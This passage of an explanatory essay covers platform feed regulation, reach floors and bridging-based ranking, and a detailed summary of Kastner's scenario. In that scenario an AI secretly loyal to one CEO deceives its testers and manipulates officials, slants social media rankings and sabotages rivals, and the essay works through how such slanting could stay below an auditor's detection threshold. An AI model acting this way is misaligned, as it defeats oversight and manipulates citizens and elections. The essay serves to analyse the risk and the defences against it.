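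In the United States, the Constitution therefore probably protects a platform owner who promotes friendly speakers and demotes critics, and courts would probably strike down a law requiring equal treatment.

Defenders of the DSA reply that it mostly regulates procedure. It doesn't list opinions that platforms must promote or hide, and companies can challenge decisions in court, as X is doing. Disclosure also constrains governments, because researchers with access to ranking data could notice a topic losing reach after a minister complained about it. Without any rules, platform owners alone would hold the same power over speech.

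The reply is convincing for disclosure, the alternative feed and data access. It is weaker for the duty to reduce risks, since a platform may have to change its ranking to comply, and officials then judge whether the change is enough. The Venice Commission would go further, with rules to stop algorithms from favouring some candidates and to keep "a balance in the visibility of electoral content". Somebody would have to define balance, and if a small party gets 5% of the vote and 20% of the engagement, a regulator could defend either figure as its fair share of visibility.

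Both critics and defenders of the DSA can cite Romania. The state cancelled a vote partly because of what a feed had shown people, which is the kind of intervention critics fear. But the judges relied on the constitution and election law, and could have reached the same decision without the DSA.

### A guaranteed minimum of reach

Another approach would leave the top of the feed alone and help the speakers with the least reach. In *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026), Étienne Brown of the University of Ottawa starts from fellow philosopher Niko Kolodny's argument that citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence politics, through informal means as well as votes. Brown argues that reach is one of those means, and that platforms distribute it very unequally. An earlier study of Twitter found that the top 1% of users got far more attention than everyone else combined.

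Brown proposes "recommendation floors", which would guarantee each verified account a minimum number of impressions (times a post is shown to somebody). In Brown's example, the median user's political posts get fewer than 500 impressions a week in total. The platform would guarantee 500 impressions for each of up to ten political posts a week, for a maximum of 5,000. It would choose the audience by interest and place, so a post in Japanese about bike lanes in Tokyo would go to people there who follow local politics. Posts that break the platform's rules wouldn't qualify.

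Those impressions would take up space in other people's feeds. If 1% of users each claimed all 5,000, users would receive an average of 50 guaranteed posts a week. The average X user sees 20 to 30 posts a day, so guaranteed posts would fill roughly a quarter to a third of that user's feed. If 4% of users claimed them, they would fill all or nearly all of it. Brown presents the numbers as an illustration and asks for simulations to set better ones. A workable floor on X would probably have to be much lower.

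The scheme also depends on verifying that each account belongs to one human. Without verification, the network of 27,217 fake accounts in Romania could have claimed 136 million impressions a week, and swarms of AI accounts could claim far more. But verification might disadvantage dissidents who need to stay anonymous.

Brown answers three objections:

- *Platforms are private property, and their owners may exclude whom they like.* Brown replies that owners' rights depend on what a space is for. A café owner can't turn people away because of their race, although the café is private. Big platforms now serve as town squares, and a blog that nobody visits is no substitute.
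- *Users would see posts they didn't choose.* They could still scroll past them or block the author, and Brown thinks this costs little compared with shutting citizens out of public debate. Existing feeds already show people posts they never asked for.
- *Influencers and platforms would lose money.* Health warnings on cigarettes also cost companies money, and Brown argues that democratic goals can justify such costs. Creators have no right to an algorithm that happens to be profitable for them.

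The second answer holds only if the floor is low, because guaranteeing a third of the feed would be a significant burden on users. Brown's first answer is a moral argument, and in the United States a law that imposed floors would conflict with the reasoning in *Moody*. A platform could still adopt them voluntarily. Brown also discusses ceilings on the reach of the most popular speakers but doesn't defend them, noting that a ceiling might stop a video of police brutality from spreading.

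### Ranking by approval across political divides

A floor gives speakers reach whether or not anyone likes what they write. *Bridging-based ranking* instead ranks posts higher when people on opposing sides like them. X already uses a version of it for Community Notes, short corrections that users write under misleading posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful.

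The software assigns each rater and each note a position on a scale that it learns from past ratings, much as the recommender built by Faverjon and colleagues learned its users' politics. Leaving out some general adjustments, it predicts a rating as

rating = note's own score + (rater's position × note's position)

The product is the part of the rating that comes from agreeing with the note's side. The rest is the note's own score, which the software uses to decide which notes to show.

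The same method could rank posts. Suppose Ann's position is 0.8 and Carl's is −0.7. Post P is strongly partisan, with a position of 0.9, and its own score is 0.05. Post Q's position is 0.1 and its own score is 0.45.

| | Ann's predicted rating | Carl's predicted rating | Post's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post P | 0.77 | −0.58 | 0.05 |
| Post Q | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

An ordinary feed would show Ann post P first because she would like it more, while bridging-based ranking would show both of them Q first.

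Bridging should make a feed less hostile, and the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues supports this indirectly. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt slightly warmer towards the other party, but the experiment demoted hostile posts and didn't promote ones with broad appeal. Bridging also works against anyone whose view is unpopular on both sides, as many reformers' views were at first. A floor would protect such speakers. Bridging requires the platform to estimate each user's politics too, so a feed that ranked posts by those estimates could hardly count as the DSA's option without profiling.

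Bridging might not have stopped Georgescu's campaign either. Videos about the qualities of a good president could appeal to people of all parties, and many voters reportedly didn't know where he stood politically. Bridging would be harder for fake accounts to exploit than a simple count of likes, because they would first have to build records that placed them on both sides, but AI agents with long memories and varied opinions could do that.

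Brown cites *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), in which Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg tested several changes to feeds on a simulated network whose users were played by language models. Bridging weakened the link between partisanship and engagement but concentrated attention on fewer accounts, worsening the inequality that Brown wants to reduce. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but amplified extreme posts. Simulated users may not behave like real ones, but a platform that adopted bridging could check for the same side effect by measuring how its users' reach changed.

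## A scenario in which one AI secretly runs the feeds

The Digital Services Act requires companies to explain their feeds, which they can do only if they know what their own software is doing. Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025) describes an imagined future in which they don't, because one AI writes the ranking code for most social networks and secretly works for one man. The story was published by the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of how AI might overtake people. It uses the same imaginary company and dates as *AI 2027*. Nothing like it has happened, and Kastner calls it one plausible story among a few that seem about equally likely.

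### How the story goes

The company, OpenBrain, leads the world in AI. In 2027 its chief executive fears that the government will push him aside, so he makes the company's AIs secretly loyal to him. They appear to follow the company's published rules, but their real aim is to advance his interests. The company's oversight fails to catch this, and each generation of the AI passes the loyalty on to the next.

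The government then puts the company under a committee, and the executive is only one of its members. Some of the others consider seizing more power, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. In early 2028 the government merges the country's advanced AI projects into one, which sidelines OpenBrain's American rivals. The rivals' chief executives suspect that the AI has a hidden loyalty and get permission to test for it, but by then the AI can fool the weaker AIs that examine it. Officials attribute the chief executives' complaints to envy.

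The AI starts to work on public opinion in late 2028. It advises the executive on his appearance, writes his speeches and suggests what he should post. It does the same for everyone else with ambitions, but does it better for him and his allies, and it quietly harms his rivals at decisive moments. It also runs the ranking software of most social media sites, or writes the code the companies use. It ranks favorable stories about the executive slightly higher and unfavorable ones slightly lower. People come to see him as unusually able and far-sighted, and a personality cult grows around him.

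A politician close to the executive wins the presidential election that year and makes him an adviser. Kastner doesn't say that the feeds decided the result. The executive then replaces the president's other advisers with his own people, until the president has no real power. The public learns this slowly, at a pace the AI chooses. An earlier version of the story ended in a military coup, but Kastner decided that an AI able to defeat an army could probably get its way with less force.

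### The assumptions and the estimate

The story depends on four assumptions that Kastner states at the start:

- Developers learn in time how to give AIs the goals they intend.
- Checking which goals an AI has remains harder than instilling them, so nobody discovers the plot.
- One company in one country has a commanding lead.
- The head of that company wants power and takes it when the chance comes.

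Kastner acknowledges a tension between the first two. If nobody can tell what an AI's goals are, it is hard to know that training has produced the intended ones. Many safety researchers doubt that developers will solve that problem in time, and Kastner agrees they may well fail. The executive would therefore be gambling too. An AI that serves him would look much the same from outside as one that uses him until it can discard him. Kastner hopes this might put some people off trying.

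Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AIs don't take over by themselves. With a 30% chance of an AI takeover, the overall range falls to 1.4% to 14%. These estimates are guesses, and they cover every way an executive might do it, so the chance of this particular scenario is lower. They leave out takeovers by a small group, which would raise the total.

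### Control of many platforms

Separate companies run X, TikTok, YouTube and Meta's networks, and each has its own ranking system. One AI could come to control all of these systems if every company used it to run its feed, or if every company's engineers used it to write code and stopped checking that code closely. The second route seems easier, because no company would have to decide to give the AI control.

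Writing the feed's code wouldn't be enough for the AI to promote one man's stories secretly, because any engineer could see the line of code that did it. A bias inside a trained model would be better hidden, since nobody can spot a preference by reading the model's millions of numbers, but the AI would then also need influence over the training.

The AI would also have to keep control of the feeds. A company that suspected manipulation could go back to an older ranking system or a chronological feed. People would still see the accounts they had started to follow, as in the experiment on X, but the AI could no longer choose new ones for them.

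### Speeches, advice and sabotage

For the AI to write everyone's speeches, people would have to trust its drafts, and writers in the British experiment on political paragraphs usually left theirs unchanged. A politician given a slightly duller speech than the AI could have written would have no better version to compare it with. Somebody could test for favouritism by sending the AI the same request under two names, but an AI that recognised the test could treat both names alike.

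An AI could sabotage a rival at decisive moments with much less reach than it would need to sway opinion through a feed. One bad piece of advice on the day of a scandal could hurt the rival more than months of slightly lower visibility. But the AI would have to know which moments were decisive, and the rival would have to rely on it then. Advisers, friends and mistakes by opponents would also affect the outcome, so the AI couldn't be sure of succeeding.

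### How few votes could decide an election

Suppose 200 people vote and split evenly. If one of them changes sides, one side loses a vote and the other gains it, so the result is 101 to 99 and the margin moves by one percentage point. If the same person stays at home instead, the result is 100 to 99 and the margin moves by about half a point.

Real elections can be that close. In 2024 Donald Trump won Wisconsin by about 0.9 points, Michigan by 1.4 and Pennsylvania by 1.7. If one voter in 100 in each of those states had switched from Trump to Kamala Harris, she would have become president.

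Controlling many platforms matters so much in this scenario because the more people an AI reaches, the smaller the share of them it must persuade. To change 1 in 200 votes across a country through X alone, which about a fifth of American adults use, it would have to change the votes of 1 in 40 people there. If it controlled feeds that reached four voters in five, it would need to change only 1 in 160 of their votes.

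These figures are net, so if the AI wins over three voters in 200 and its clumsier efforts drive two away, the margin moves by only one point.

### Why a shift in attitude may not become a vote

Most experiments report how far people move on a scale, and a person can move a long way without changing sides. Suppose voters rate two candidates on a single scale from 0 to 100 and vote for the second candidate if their rating is above 50. If a campaign moves everybody 2 points towards the second candidate, only the people who started between 48 and 50 change their votes.

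If voters are spread evenly along the scale, the band from 48 to 50 holds 2% of them, and a 2-point shift moves the margin by 4 points. But in a polarised country most people sit near one end or the other. If only one voter in 20 is between 40 and 60, the band holds about 0.5% of voters, and the same shift moves the margin by one point.

The effect also fades over time. The chatbots that beat expert debaters kept about 15% of their effect after five to ten months. If the campaign's shift faded by the same proportion before polling day, the margin would move by about 0.15 points. A feed might make up for some of this by repeating its message every day.

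People may also change their minds about a subject without changing their vote. Seven weeks of X's algorithm made some users more hostile to the investigations into Trump without making them feel more Republican. The link to voting is even less direct in Kastner's story, where voters' admiration for a company's chief executive has to become support for a politician he is close to. Votes also depend on prices, party loyalty and the other candidate.

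Following progressive political commentators made people more likely to report voting for Harris, but those participants were paid to watch for months. The AI in this scenario instead makes changes too slight for users to notice.

### Staying hidden

A larger slant in the feeds changes more minds but is easier to detect. Suppose half the posts about the executive would normally be favourable, and the AI raises that to 55%. An auditor who collects 100 posts about him has a margin of error of about 10 points and would see nothing unusual. With 400 posts the margin is about 5 points, so the slant is at the limit of what the auditor could detect. With 1,600 posts it is about 2.5 points, and the slant would show clearly.

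The auditor would still have to know that half is the normal figure. The executive's company would be producing new medicines and consumer goods, so favourable posts about him might be more common for honest reasons. A chronological feed offers one baseline, but the AI in this scenario writes for many of the people who post, which would slant that feed too. Outside checks such as the EU's data access rules would help most if researchers had started collecting figures before the AI took over the ranking.

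Most users would probably not notice a change in their feeds, just as most participants didn't when researchers re-ranked hostile posts on X. But the executive's rivals would be looking for one, and in the story they suspect him from the start. They fail because officials don't believe them.

Kastner thinks a government that took the problem seriously could prevent secret loyalties, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AIs from developing harmful goals of their own. The scenario ends with proposals for early transparency about what goes on inside AI companies, tamper-proof oversight of all their staff, including the chief executive, and a requirement that the AIs a company uses internally follow the same published rules as those it sells.

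### No rival AI to expose it

Another company's AI could compare what different people see in their feeds, check the executive's record and publish the result. It could also write better speeches for his opponents. Kastner therefore has the government effectively shut down the other American projects before the manipulation of the feeds begins. In the story, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of them, and the government acts because it wants to stay ahead of China.

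This may be the most demanding condition, because it requires a government to act against several rich companies at once. Kastner mentions other routes, such as buying up most of the new chips or hacking the rivals' AIs, but is unsure whether hacking would work. If several companies remained close competitors, each would have a strong commercial reason to expose a competitor's secret loyalty.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would make the condition even harder to meet. They might be too weak to detect a loyalty inside a much stronger AI, but they could still count favourable and unfavourable posts.

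### Whether slanted feeds could bring anyone to power

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader argued that slightly slanted media and slight sabotage of opponents wouldn't matter much, because many people and groups compete for power and push back. The reader guessed, with low confidence, that such methods could raise the executive's odds of success at most tenfold.

What a tenfold increase means depends on the starting point:

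| Chance without the manipulation | Odds | Odds multiplied by ten | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 10 to 999 | About 1% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | About 9% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | About 53% |

The reader thought the executive's starting chance of taking over, without any secret loyalty, was very small, so the executive would probably still fail. The reader added that a starting chance as high as 10% would be alarming by itself.

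The same reader compared the scenario to TikTok. A few years ago the company could have changed what a large share of young Americans saw, but the reader doubted that it could have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power, even one who started from as strong a position as the executive. Shifting the balance of power that far without the losers noticing seemed very hard. An AI that tried would have to act fairly blatantly and then discredit anyone who pointed this out, which is a different and riskier plan than the one in the story.

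Kastner replied that feeds are only part of the plan. The AI is active all over the internet and can fit its nudges to each person. It understands what every important actor wants and knows, and it can coordinate its influence on all of them. The executive can take credit for the benefits the AI brings. He also starts with power and prestige, so someone like him might have risen that far with luck and political skill. Kastner tentatively thinks that with these advantages, even an AI only as good at politics as the best humans would have a good chance of success.

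In experiments, personal information barely made chatbots more persuasive, so there is little experimental support for the claim that the AI would gain influence by tailoring messages to each person. But those chatbots knew only a few facts about a stranger, while the AI in this scenario has read the drafts and heard the plans of the people it is trying to steer. The claim about coordination is stronger, because a rival who gets poor advice, poor coverage and a worried donor in the same week may not see that they are connected.

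The two largely agreed that an AI with wildly superhuman political skill would probably succeed, and the AI in *AI 2027* has that level of skill by the end of 2027. They disagreed about an AI only as skilled as the best human politicians.

Another reader noted that there is plenty of research on nudging large groups of people, but saw no evidence that an AI could get particular individuals to do particular things, as the story requires with the committee and the president. Someone else replied that the AI may not need extraordinary charm. If it runs a company's research, it could bias the experiments that the company's leaders use to make decisions. They added that some important decisions are finely balanced, and gave the 2023 crisis on OpenAI's board as an example.

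### Whether a slight advantage would be enough

Some people think an AI would need to be only slightly more persuasive than humans, because it could work on so many people at once. One commenter compared this to defeating the US Army with robots. A single robot would have to fight far better than any soldier, but a million merely expert robots might succeed.

Napoleon and Lenin each took control of a state using human abilities. An AI with similar abilities could back many ambitious people and give more help to those who made progress. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of reaching power, backing 50 of them would give a 39% chance that at least one succeeded.

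But the risk of getting caught adds up in the same way. If each of the 50 had a 1 in 20 chance of revealing the AI's involvement, the chance that none did would be about 8%. Napoleon and Lenin rose to power during revolutions, and most people with similar ambitions have failed. An AI could wait for a crisis or try to cause one, but waiting would give others more time to find it.

Persuasion also differs from hacking a computer because people learn from the attempt while it is under way. They grow suspicious, warn one another and change the rules. Opponents can use AI too. Equally good assistants on every side would largely cancel each other out, so this argument also depends on the absence of rivals.

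Another objection is that AI should overtake people later in persuasion than in mathematics, because human minds evolved to persuade but not to do mathematics. The 2026 contest between chatbots and champion debaters has weakened that objection, at least for text. But building a political movement takes other skills, such as earning loyalty over years, and nobody has tested AI on those.

### The same result without a plotter

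*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of public opinion even if nobody planned it and every AI did what its owner asked. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of the economy for over a century. This dependence gives people influence even when they don't vote, strike or protest.

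If AI does more of the work, more income goes to those who own it. They then have the money and the motive to persuade governments and the public that replacing people is a good thing. If they succeed, they face fewer restrictions and earn more, which pays for more persuasion. This cycle doesn't require secrecy, because each company is openly defending its own profits.

Suppose a company earns $100 million a year and spends $5 million of it on lobbying and advertising, which wins it rules that raise its earnings by 10%. If it spends the same share each year with the same result, it earns about $195 million after seven years. A competitor that spends nothing on influence and gains nothing from the rules still earns $100 million. In practice, each extra dollar of lobbying would probably achieve less than the last, so growth would slow.

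Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a precedent. For decades it used its profits to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies have a similar incentive to resist some regulation, and some of their executives and investors are already doing so through Leading the Future.

Tobacco companies eventually lost much of that fight because doctors, courts and voters didn't depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would weaken such independent forces. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often the case for governments with large oil revenues. People who relied on AI systems for news, advice and companionship would hear fewer views that hadn't come through AI.

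Using one institution to correct another can also make matters worse. If a state took control of culture to protect people from manipulation by AI, it would gain great power over how they understand the world, including the state itself. Critics of the Digital Services Act raise a milder version of this worry.

Tests for secret loyalties would find nothing wrong in this case. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence directly, for example by measuring how much widely read or watched material comes from people and how much from AI. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

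The argument is a chain of reasoning, and the weakest step concerning public opinion may be the claim that money can buy it. Paid persuasion has small effects when rivals pay for the opposite message, and AI companies don't all want the same rules. Anthropic, for example, has funded a group opposed to Leading the Future. The loop would be stronger on questions where the whole industry agreed, such as whether AI should replace workers at all.

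### How 272 experts rated the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own.

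One of the 24 risks was "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which includes automated censorship and propaganda meant to manipulate politics and opinion. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 22.1% included it, putting it third behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the concentration of power through AI (23.5%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists.

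This risk was not in the top five for expected severity. Only people who said they had expertise in a risk rated its severity, and 96 of the 272 rated this one. Concentration of power, which is closer to what happens to the executive and in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ranked fourth. The experts gave it an 18% chance (12% to 25% with the margin of error) of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The study's definition of a catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

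Even if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 11% for concentrated power and between 5% and 10% for influence at scale. One expert thought the danger to elections was overwhelmingly high without precautions, but that transparency rules and limits on access to AI would greatly reduce it.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are not trained forecasters, that specialists often give higher chances of disaster than good forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The category is also so broad that an expert who feared police cameras and one who feared slanted feeds would have ticked the same box, so the 22.1% doesn't show how many were thinking of anything like Kastner's story.

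The experts thought ordinary users and the public were the most exposed to nearly all the risks, and that AI developers and governments were the most responsible for reducing them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that voluntary action by companies won't be enough, because a company that slows down for safety bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. It adds that guardrails on AI models may not solve problems caused by market concentration, and that governments may also need competition policy and labour protections.
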